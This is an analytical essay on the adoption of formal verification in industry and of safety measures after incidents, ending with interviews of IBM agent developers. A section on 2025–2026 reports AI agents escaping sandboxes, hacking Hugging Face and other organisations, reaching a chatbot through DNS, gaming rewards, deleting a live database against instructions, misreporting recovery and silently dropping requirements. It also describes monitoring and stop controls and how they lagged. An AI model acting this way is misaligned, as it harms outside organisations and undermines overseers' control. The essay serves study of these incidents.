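The 2015 article *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that engineers at every level learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. One of them had designed the copying and recovery mechanisms of DynamoDB, a database that keeps customers' data in several data centres. He had already tested the design extensively with simulated failures and written informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and describing the design in it, and the TLA+ model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries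 that could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had not found the fault, and the shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps.

Another engineer described an algorithm with a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The checker found the bug in seconds. It then showed that the team's fix, which had passed review, did not work.

These results came early and took little effort, but they apply only to the design. Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how they would know that the code matched the verified design, and were told that they wouldn't. Those presenting the method called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", because many engineers assumed that formal methods were impractical.

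By 2015 seven AWS teams were using TLA+, and managers set aside time for it in their annual plans. *TLA+ at AWS*, the abstract of a 2023 talk, reports more than 100 models made inside Amazon. But Brooker and Desai reported in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025) that many engineers had struggled to learn TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams. Since 2019 AWS has also developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as components that exchange messages, which is closer to how they already think about their software.

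The two accounts are compatible. Some of the early users had taught themselves TLA+ on evenings and weekends, so two to three weeks is probably a fair estimate for keen engineers and too low for the rest. Surveys of people who already use formal methods have the same problem, but here the company later extended TLA+ to less enthusiastic engineers and reported what happened.

AWS now reserves full proof mostly for critical security boundaries, such as the code that checks permissions. Elsewhere it relies more on model checking, randomised tests and simulated failures. It also compares the logs of running systems with the behaviour that a P model allows, as a partial check that the code follows the design.

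Formal verification also had benefits beyond preventing faults. By modelling how one of its databases commits changes, AWS found a safe way to cut network round trips from 2 to 1.5. Engineers are usually reluctant to change a working protocol, but checking the new one first made the change much less risky. Speed improvements are also easier to demonstrate to managers than prevented failures.

### The AWS LibCrypto proofs

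AWS worked with Galois, a company that sells research and engineering in formal methods, to produce proofs for two widely used algorithms in LibCrypto, AWS's general-purpose cryptographic library. One algorithm is for encryption and the other is for computing digital fingerprints of data. Boston, Breese and colleagues (2021) report in *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* that the work took about nine person-months over six months, including some improvements to the tools. The four core engineers came from a group that had worked on verification continuously for four years.

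The proofs showed that the code makes no memory errors and gives the same output as a mathematical description of each algorithm. They covered only certain fixed input sizes, chosen to exercise every branch. Extending them later to inputs of any size took nearly as much work as the original proofs.

The cost was modest partly because cryptography has unusually clear specifications. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) adds that a few difficult steps account for most of the cost of a proof, and that code written without verification in mind contains more of them. The gain over testing was hard to see because the code came from older libraries that people had tested and audited for more than a decade. The proofs mostly added confidence to code that was already very good.

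The proofs have also kept working as the library changes. Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) reports that every change to the library must pass them, and that around 16 of the 616 changes proposed in 2023 (about 2.6%) needed fixes to the proofs. Running all the proofs takes about half an hour. *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* (Harrison, 2024) reports that every function in s2n-bignum, AWS's library of cryptographic arithmetic, has a proof. For one encryption method on Amazon's own processors, engineers found optimisations that could raise throughput by up to 94%, and proved that the faster code was correct.

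### What companies pay for again

| | seL4 | Intel Core i7 | TLA+ at AWS | AWS LibCrypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | About 20 person-years for the proof | About 20 person-years | Two to three weeks to a first useful result | About nine person-months for two algorithms |
| Staff | Researchers | Specialist verification engineers | Ordinary engineers, at first mostly keen ones | Experienced proof specialists |
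| Property | C code matches an abstract description | Operations and control logic match their specifications | A design keeps its promises, usually in a small model | Code matches the algorithm at fixed input sizes |
| Early results | Faults in the design | Nightly checks that built on earlier projects | Design faults within weeks | No memory errors |
| Gain over testing | 144 more defects in lightly tested code | Fewest escaped bugs of any cluster; less testing | Faults that tests and reviews had missed | More confidence in heavily audited code |
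| Repetition | Funded as research | Virtually all Core projects | More than 100 models by 2023 | Proofs rerun on every change |

A company's decision to repeat a project is better evidence that a method was worth its cost than a successful research project is. The company already knows the cost and the results, whereas a research project can succeed by showing that something is possible, even if nobody would pay to do it again. Repetition isn't conclusive evidence, because Intel's second project was cheaper than the first and a company may also keep a method because its specialists defend it. These accounts were also written by specialists or enthusiastic users. Still, it is hard to believe that Intel would have kept using formal verification for two decades if its managers thought testing alone was as good.

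### Why most prospective clients say no

Mike Dodds spent years on sales calls for Galois, and in most cases he and the client could not find a project worth doing. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* (2025), he says this is because many formal methods projects would cost the client more than they are worth. The costs he counts include staff time and training, and the benefits include being able to sleep at night.

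Part of the trouble is that a typical theorem-proving project yields almost no benefit until most of the money is spent. The team writes definitions, then proves minor results, and proves the main theorem only at the end. Testing is useful much earlier, because a few tests usually find some bugs, but after that further spending adds little. When a client named a budget, Dodds sometimes had to reply that it would pay only for some definitions. Clients usually didn't call back if he then suggested taking four times as long and spending eight times as much.

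He also found that developers often didn't want a higher level of correctness, even at some companies that make vehicles and aircraft. They had already allowed for bugs and security flaws, and many other things mattered more to them. One maker of high-assurance systems believed that its product was already more reliable than its competitor's and that reliability didn't affect its sales. The company's problem was compliance testing, which required its engineers to write millions of tests by hand. This delayed releases and made the work hard to staff, but the company couldn't sell the product without the tests. A method that reduced this work would have been very useful to the company even if it didn't prevent any bugs.

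Success is also hard to define and explain. The result of a project may be a theorem a thousand lines long, which the client can't read. For LibCrypto, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what the proofs do and do not cover. But as engineers explain a result to executives, and executives to the publicity department, the caveats tend to disappear until the company announces that its system has no bugs. If somebody later finds a serious bug, the client feels cheated, even if the bug was in a part the proofs didn't cover.

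Finally, many clients have cheaper methods they haven't used. A company with no test suite should probably write one first. Dodds calls the usual approach, in which formal methods come after every cheaper method, "gold plating", and he thinks it limits the market to a few critical components owned by rich and cautious organisations. Formal methods can't easily replace the cheaper methods altogether, because code review and documentation have other uses and certification often requires particular tests. Dodds favours tools that combine testing and proof.

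### A worked example of early value

Suppose the faults in a component would cost its owner $300,000, and a month of either testing or proof work costs $30,000. Testing prevents $80,000 of losses in the first month and half as much in each following month. The proof takes six months and prevents all the losses, but only once it is finished.

| Months paid for | Money spent | Losses prevented by testing | Losses prevented by proof |
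|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 180,000 | 157,500 | 300,000 |

A third month of testing would prevent only 20,000 dollars of losses, so the owner should stop after two months, with a net gain of 60,000 dollars. A proof that is sure to succeed is better, with a net gain of 120,000 dollars.

But proofs are hard to budget for. If a proof has a probability p of being finished within six months and is otherwise worthless, its expected gain in dollars is 300,000p − 180,000, which is more than 60,000 only if p is above 0.8. If the owner has already done two months of testing, the remaining faults would cost 180,000 dollars, the same as the proof, so even a proof that was certain to succeed would only break even. Kaivola and colleagues described this problem at Intel.

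A proof is easier to buy in stages. If the first two months established that the component has no memory errors, and this alone prevented $90,000 in losses, a client who then cancelled the rest would still be $30,000 ahead. The LibCrypto team proved memory safety first, though mainly because that stage carries most of the technical risk.

### Are engineers mostly rational?

Dodds thinks engineers are mostly rational about costs and benefits within the limits of their own systems, so a formal method will spread if it becomes cheaper or solves a problem they care about. He disagrees with some advocates of formal methods, who think the engineers who reject them do so because they are unaware, conservative or put off by poor interfaces.

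The project records partly support him. AWS uses full proof where a failure would be very expensive, and cheaper methods in most other places. Intel kept using proof where its engineers had mature techniques and could replace testing with it. Donaldson, a researcher rather than a seller, made a similar choice. After about twelve years on formal methods, he moved mainly to fuzzing because it quickly found real bugs in very large programs and developers fixed them.

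Amazon's early experience with formal methods is harder to reconcile with this view. The engineer who introduced TLA+ there had not originally considered formal methods, because they were widely believed to suit only tiny problems and to give little benefit for the effort. He changed his mind after reading that another researcher had used one to find serious bugs in a well-known system. He then had to present the method to his colleagues without its usual vocabulary. These engineers may have reasoned sensibly from their beliefs about formal methods, but those beliefs were wrong, and correcting them increased adoption even though the methods took as much effort to use as before. Brooker and Desai likewise say that even experienced developers who join AWS often don't know about deterministic simulation, a much more accessible technique.

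Sales calls are also a biased source. Dodds spoke only to people interested enough to take a call, and they may have given polite reasons for refusing to buy. He would not have spoken to companies that had never heard of formal methods or had dismissed them without a thought, so he would see less ignorance than there is. But a seller has little to gain from saying that his product is often a poor purchase, which makes that part of his account more credible.

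It is also hard to test whether a refusal was "rational", because almost any refusal can be made to look reasonable afterwards if the drawbacks include friction and the benefits include peace of mind. As with Shlegeris's pressure and inconvenience, a proper test would need estimates of both the drawbacks and the benefits from before the companies decided. A choice that is rational for a company may still be bad for outsiders.

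### When AI writes the proofs

If cost is the main obstacle, adoption should rise when proofs become much cheaper, and AI is now making them cheaper. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). He calculated that seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code, and argued that in most systems bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. AI could reverse this, and it also increases the demand for proofs, because people would rather not review large amounts of AI-written code by hand. He expected writing the specification to become the difficult part, and suspected that culture would soon be the limiting factor, because engineers would take time to realise that the methods had become practical.

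The technical part of his forecast has held up well. Proof is a good task for AI because a separate program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof, so the AI's mistakes only waste time. Donaldson says that the best models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement. With AI, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof language he had never used. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith 2026) reports that Claude wrote that many lines in October 2026 for the open-source libraries it verified. That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but line counts are a poor measure of work when a machine writes the lines, and the seL4 proof establishes a much richer property.

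*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (July 2026) calls the fees for writing proofs with AI models prohibitively high. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that saves money by matching the effort to each part of a proof, since some parts need no model and others need extended reasoning. Fees are likely to fall, but companies will probably still have to decide which components are worth proving.

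AI may also reduce the work of maintaining proofs. AWS engineers used the verification language Dafny for the service that decides whether customers' requests are allowed. According to Donaldson, unstable proofs became a bigger problem as the code grew, until they delayed releases. He thinks an AI agent could detect broken proofs and repair them. He is less optimistic about fully automatic methods such as model checking, because AI cannot reduce the number of states a system has.

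Cheaper proofs will not be a clean test of whether cost explains adoption, because AI has also changed the benefits of proof. Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. If that is right, bugs will cost companies more than they did when those companies decided to tolerate them. AI also makes testing and bug-hunting cheaper, which makes proof less attractive by comparison. If adoption rises over the next few years, it will be hard to say how much of the rise came from cheaper proofs and how much from fear of attack.

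### Specifications as the remaining cost

Suppose that in the worked example, $50,000 of the $180,000 goes to writing and reviewing the specification and $130,000 to the proof. If AI makes the proof ten times cheaper, the total falls to $63,000, and the project is well worth doing even after two months of testing. Making the proof free would save only another $13,000, because the remaining $50,000 is the cost of deciding what to prove.

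Specifications were already a weak point before AI wrote proofs. Three of the five faults that Intel's proof missed came from specifications. Boston and colleagues considered specifications the most likely place for an accidental error in the LibCrypto project, so a member of the verification team and an AWS expert reviewed every line of them. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which describes an AI system for proofs about software timing, states that no one can fully automate checking whether a formal statement captures what people meant.

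The problem may get worse when AI also writes the code. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The code passed all the tests, and a proof would also have succeeded if the specification hadn't required the data to persist.

Some specifications are easy to obtain. In the Anthropic project, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the team automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved for every input up to the size limit. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The team avoided writing specifications by hand, mostly by choosing properties that nearly every program should have, such as freedom from memory errors. Standards can also supply specifications,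 as in cryptography and data compression, but there is usually no comparable source for a company's rules about refunds or discounts.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, takes up a harder version of the problem. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a popular tool for randomised testing, and he likes formal verification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he objects to three ways in which people have proposed to use it to make AI safe:

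- **Proving things about a model's weights**, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He considers even a small model of a few billion weights far too large for existing tools.
- **Proving that an AI system is safe in a model of the world.** Somebody must then show that this model matches the real world closely enough, so the problem has only moved. One proposal would require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is harmless to people, which he thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.
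- **Building verified software tools instead of general AI.** He is broadly in favour of verified software, but thinks machine learning will outperform it at many tasks. A tool that gives advice also becomes an agent as soon as someone adds a loop that carries out the advice.

None of this contradicts Kleppmann, who was writing about ordinary programs. Cheaper proofs might eventually weaken the objection about size, but they won't answer the objection about the real world, because a proof checker can't establish whether a description of the world is true. A developer could prove that the refund agent's guardrail code enforces the 200-dollar limit, but the rule against misleading customers would still lack a precise specification.

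### Use in software companies in 2026

There is little evidence that ordinary software companies have started to use AI-written proofs. The most relevant case comes from Anthropic, which builds agents and is not an ordinary software company. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads its coding agent Claude Code, had a Claude model write Lean, and sometimes TLA+, descriptions of the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including faults in how simultaneous tasks interact. Tolmach and Klaus note that this is an effective way to find bugs but does not establish that the code is correct. As adoption, it counts as a successful trial but is not yet evidence of regular use.

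It also fits Dodds's account rather well. The work took very little effort and almost immediately produced a benefit that any programmer could inspect, without anyone having to finish or read a main theorem.

Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) says that formal methods are becoming more common in audits because AI tools have become better at them. Least Authority sells such audits, so it is well placed to notice a change in demand but also has an interest in reporting one. According to TWiT's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026), Google DeepMind has built AlphaProof Code, which proves properties of compiled programs. This is another case of an AI laboratory producing proofs, and there is no information about who will maintain them. A British government research agency is funding Donaldson's new project,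 which aims to verify the software that runs large language models for many users at once.

Most of the published work in 2026 still comes from AI laboratories, sellers and researchers, much as seL4 did. This would be expected so soon after the price fell, whether or not companies eventually adopt formal verification. If cost has been the main obstacle, companies should adopt it first where specifications already exist and a failure is expensive, as in cryptography, file formats and access control. If proofs for such code become cheap and its maintainers still don't run them, Kleppmann's cultural explanation will become more plausible, as will the simpler explanation that the maintainers don't mind the bugs.

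## Incidents, rules and customers as causes of adoption

Engineering practice has often improved after accidents, but in the clearest cases somebody had already developed a suitable method. Standing requirements, such as certification rules and customers' contracts, also affect companies that have had no accident, though companies can respond by producing paperwork without changing how they work. After a run of agent incidents in 2026, the companies that train the largest AI models adopted new safeguards within days or weeks. Most of these were established security methods, and it is too early to know how many will last.

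### Three software failures

The Pentium processor Intel sold in 1994 sometimes gave slightly wrong answers when dividing, because a lookup table in its division circuit lacked several entries. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, made the fault public on 30 October. On 20 December Intel offered to replace any affected chip, and it later took a charge of $475 million. Bar Kama and Kaivola's account of Intel's response implies that mathematical proof became standard for checking the part of the processor that calculates around 2000. Intel's competitor AMD acted sooner, working with theorem-proving specialists in 1995 to check the division algorithm of its K5 processor before releasing the chip.

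A usable method was nearly ready. In 1986 Randal Bryant published an efficient way for computers to handle logical formulas. He and Carl Seger later used it for a form of symbolic simulation, the technique Intel applied to the Core i7. Seger joined Intel in 1995. Division also has an exact specification, which most software lacks. Intel might well have adopted proof anyway as its chips grew more complex, but probably later.

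On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused its guidance software from Ariane 4. During the flight, the software produced a number too large to store in 16 bits, and both guidance computers shut down. The engineers had considered this kind of error and protected four of the seven variables at risk. They left the other three unprotected because those values could not get too large on Ariane 4's flight path.

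In July the inquiry board recommended checking the range of values that variables in the flight software could take. Static analysers based on abstract interpretation, a theory from 1977, calculate these ranges. Researchers at INRIA, the French computing institute, applied such an analyser to software for later Ariane 5 flights. One of the researchers, Alain Deutsch, co-founded PolySpace in 1999 to sell the technology.

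The accident gave this research an important early user, but an analyser might not have prevented the accident. If the analyser had assumed Ariane 4's flight path, it would have given no warning. Without that assumption, it would have warned about a conversion that the engineers had already examined and accepted. The fault resembles the one in `limit_for`, which is harmless until somebody adds a caller that passes level 4.

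In July and September 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's web server software. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent employees a memo that put security ahead of new features, and Windows developers then stopped other work for about two months to take training and look for flaws. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, followed in 2003. In 2004 Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for nearly all its products. These rules include static analysis and a security review before release, and they were still in use two decades later.

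Here too, the tools existed before the reform. Microsoft had bought the maker of the static analyser PREfix in 1999 and was already using PREfix on Windows. The main effect of the worms seems to have been that managers gave security more time. Of the three cases, this is the best example of lasting change, although it took four worms and almost three years to go from the first emergency to a compulsory rule.

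### Studies of many organisations

Three famous cases can't show how often organisations learn from failure. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the lessons from failures faded more slowly. However, a failed launch is expensive and obvious, whereas an agent can do harm for months before anybody notices. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) found a less durable effect among drug companies, which paid more attention to safety after serious errors but later drifted back towards other goals.

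Data breaches are more like agent incidents. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that American healthcare organisations had fewer later security failures when they invested before a breach rather than in response to one. Outside pressure was also associated with better security, but it reduced the benefit of investing early. Voluntary investment may therefore be more effective, or the organisations that choose it may simply be better run.

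Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied symbolic adoption in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, using data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology worked less well in hospitals that the researchers classed as symbolic adopters, which tended to be smaller, older and run for profit. But they inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from the hospitals' characteristics and breach records, and did not observe whether staff used the technology. A shortage of security staff at small hospitals could produce the same pattern.

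### Requirements that do not wait for an accident

Aircraft makers have a reason to spend money on verification even without a recent crash, because they cannot sell an aircraft without certification. The main standard for aviation software, DO-178C, is stricter for software whose failure would do more harm. At the highest level, developers must show that their tests exercise each condition that can change a decision in the code. A 2011 supplement lets them replace some tests with proofs. Since developers must verify the software thoroughly with or without proof, a proof can pay for itself by reducing the cost of testing, as it did at Intel.

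The European railway standard highly recommends formal methods at the highest safety levels. A supplier may leave out a highly recommended technique but then has to justify the alternative, whereas in most software companies the engineer who wants a proof has to make the case for it.

Buyers can impose similar requirements by contract. Carmakers commonly expect suppliers to follow MISRA C, a set of rules for safer C programming first published in 1998. Checking thousands of files against these rules by hand would be tedious, so suppliers buy static analysers. Such a requirement works even when the supplier sees no benefit in it, as with the compliance tests at Dodds's prospective client.

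Requirements can also start with an incident and then weaken. In December 2020 investigators found that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company that supplied many US government agencies. A presidential order in May 2021 led to a rule requiring companies that sell software to the government to attest that they follow secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide rule and left the decision to each agency. A company can sign an attestation without changing how it works, so such rules are especially open to symbolic adoption.

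### Agent incidents in 2025 and 2026

Replit is a product developer whose agent writes and runs programs for customers. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out, although he had told it to make no changes. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Within days Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit was separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Software companies have long taken this precaution, so Replit did not need new research to adopt it.

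A much larger incident began in early July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's agents used an internal software package service as a message board and a route to the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds took part in the attack. The package service had become unstable on 4 July and staff began a security response the next day, but OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

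OpenAI then paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also cites preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so these measures can't be attributed to the incident alone.

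OpenAI's disclosure of the escape on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In three incidents, the earliest from April, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator, it did. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the break-in. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have led to no change, because nobody knew about them.

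The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

Anthropic's latest change followed much milder incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around data restrictions and running commands on a server through a basic software flaw. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

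| Event | Measure adopted | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Separate development and live databases | Days to the announcement |
| Claude models break into real systems during tests, January to July 2026 | Cyber evaluations stopped, then restarted with real-time blocking and stronger isolation | Months after the first break-ins, but the same day that Anthropic found signs of them |
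| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Risky runs paused; stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Pause immediately after discovery; new requirements public in four weeks |
| Claude takes unauthorised actions in UK government tests, reported 4 August 2026 | Internet access no longer standard | Less than 12 weeks after the report |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot, 20 September 2026 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models paused until 1 October; two more layers of blocking | Pause from the day of the incident; blocking added during the pause |
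| Claude takes unintended actions on real websites, reported 9 October 2026 | No live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | Announced along with the incidents |

Companies that did not have the accident also changed their practice, though nearly all of them build or test the most advanced models. Meta disclosed a similar break-in in early August and attributed it to a misconfiguration by an outside testing company (Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). These incidents provide little evidence about the thousands of product developers who never run such tests.

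### Whether the measures changed the work

OpenAI's September incident tested its August reforms. An agent working on a search task found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, meeting the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August. A person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it (Stan 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Under the August rules, staff were to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

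The August reforms were therefore incomplete, but they were more than symbolic. The monitoring caught a real escape. OpenAI estimated that it used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, and few companies would use that much just for appearances. In July OpenAI had also tested new safeguards by replaying situations in which an internal model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, the test used a small set of known cases, and the September agent escaped by a route that OpenAI had overlooked.

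By November OpenAI could stop its agents faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the wider policy. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has its strongest models keep trying to break through the barriers. These measures directly address the failures of July and September, but US lawmakers were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which gave OpenAI another reason to want to stop its models quickly.

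Nearly all the measures in the table isolate or monitor agents. Anthropic also found that its models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents only early research on the causes of this behaviour, whereas the new monitoring and isolation were running within weeks. In the software histories too, accidents mostly increased the use of methods that were ready. A training method that needs two more years of research may gain funding after an incident, but not immediate adoption.

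Anthropic has also turned some of the lessons into requirements for its partners. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, which includes these:

- keep tests off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation;
- let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test starts;
- make sure that the task has a solution, because agents are more likely to go out of bounds when it doesn't;
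- tell the model what it must not do, instead of making claims about its surroundings that may be false.

Anthropic has resumed outside cyber evaluations with these practices in place, so an evaluator that refused them would presumably lose access. This is a customer's demand, much like a carmaker's, and it also applies to evaluators that have had no incident.

### A delay that no incident prompted

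In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If his account is accurate, companies sometimes take safety measures that slow them down substantially even when no accident has prompted them.

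But Anthropic had spent the previous four months reporting incidents, and these could have raised its standards even if no single one caused the delay. It had also gone public less than two weeks before the announcement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so it had new investors who might want reassurance. Some critics consider the delay far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development.

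Anthropic's spring work is perhaps a better counterexample, because it began before the company knew about any of the break-ins. In early April its security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after repairs.

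Smaller failures had prompted part of this. In February Anthropic had discarded three days of training because the model was learning to fool its reward system, and it had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning. A company that looks for its own mistakes can therefore reform without a public accident. But Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the break-ins happened. The summer's incidents seem to have prompted it to extend its existing safety work to evaluations.

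### What the law requires of agent builders

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest model developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also bars them from making materially false statements about whether they follow their framework. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Following a code of practice is one way for them to show that they comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

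Both laws mostly require developers to choose measures, write them down and follow them. Neither requires a developer to train without an internet connection or to monitor every action. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets these requirements, allows for internal practices beyond what the law requires. Legal duties therefore can't fully explain what OpenAI did after July. They may matter more later, because it is harder for a company to quietly drop a measure in its published framework.

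Product developers have fewer specific duties. A company that builds a refund agent on another company's model is outside California's law. The European act requires that customers know they are dealing with an AI system and imposes heavier duties for certain uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. Ordinary law still applies. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Such rulings give companies a reason to prevent these errors, but companies can still choose how. In the United States, states have led on regulation so far, and politicians in Washington disagree about whether federal law should override state laws (Lotz).

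OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a stricter rule, under which developers, including OpenAI, would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. That so far fits Greenblatt's prediction that companies would struggle to make very strong safety cases. Until a regulator adopts the rule, OpenAI can relax its own version whenever it likes, whereas an aircraft maker can't relax its certification requirements.

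### Why stories of reform mislead

Journalists and researchers rarely write about incidents that change nothing. Suppose 100 companies have similar incidents and 20 of them reform. If 18 of the 20 reforms are published but only 8 of the 80 other cases are, then 69% of the published cases (18 of 26) end in reform, compared with 20% of all cases.

One well-documented failure to reform involves spreadsheets, which can change gene names without the user noticing. Researchers pointed this out in 2004, but a 2021 study still found such errors in 30.9% of scientific articles with supplementary gene lists in Excel. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) mentions the case and argues that the cost of past software failures justifies more formal verification. The errors caused no spectacular accident, and much of the harm probably fell on other researchers who later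 used the lists. Many failures by agents may also be undramatic and harm people who had no part in them.

Even when reform follows an incident, the incident may not be the cause. Models were becoming much better at hacking during the same months of 2026, which would have justified stronger isolation anyway. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad period, and the next period is likely to be better even if they do nothing. The length of the delay also depends on which date it is measured from. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations about six months after the January break-in, but on the same day it first found signs of the other break-ins.

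A better study would start from a list of incidents compiled by someone who didn't know how the companies responded. Researchers could then compare the affected companies with similar ones over the same period, and check after a year or more whether any new measures were still in use. The incident reports that California now requires could supply part of this list if researchers could obtain them. Accounts that companies publish voluntarily are less suitable, because a company is probably more willing to describe an incident when it can announce a reform at the same time.

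## What agent builders say about safety work

Most agent builders are product developers, who don't train frontier models or run the kind of tests that went wrong in 2026. They tell researchers that safety takes a lot of engineering work and often makes the agent less useful. They are most willing to do the work when a risk threatens the product, for example by driving away users. The main studies don't compare builders who adopted a safety method with similar builders who didn't, so they are better evidence of what builders find difficult than of what leads them to adopt safety methods.

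### Risks and controls at IBM

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All built agents for users, most often in customer support, IT or corporate services, and had tried to address their agents' risks.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about which risks were relevant to the product. The researchers randomly picked five of the relevant risks, and the developer ranked them by how important they were to address. The developer then chose one risk that the team had worked on and drew a diagram with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the team's controls for each, meaning anything that makes a cause less likely or a consequence less harmful. For example, a team could control the risk of a wrong refund by describing the payment tool more clearly, which makes a cause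 less likely, and by adding a way to reverse the payment, which reduces the harm.

| Obstacle | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Controls add engineering cost | 22 |
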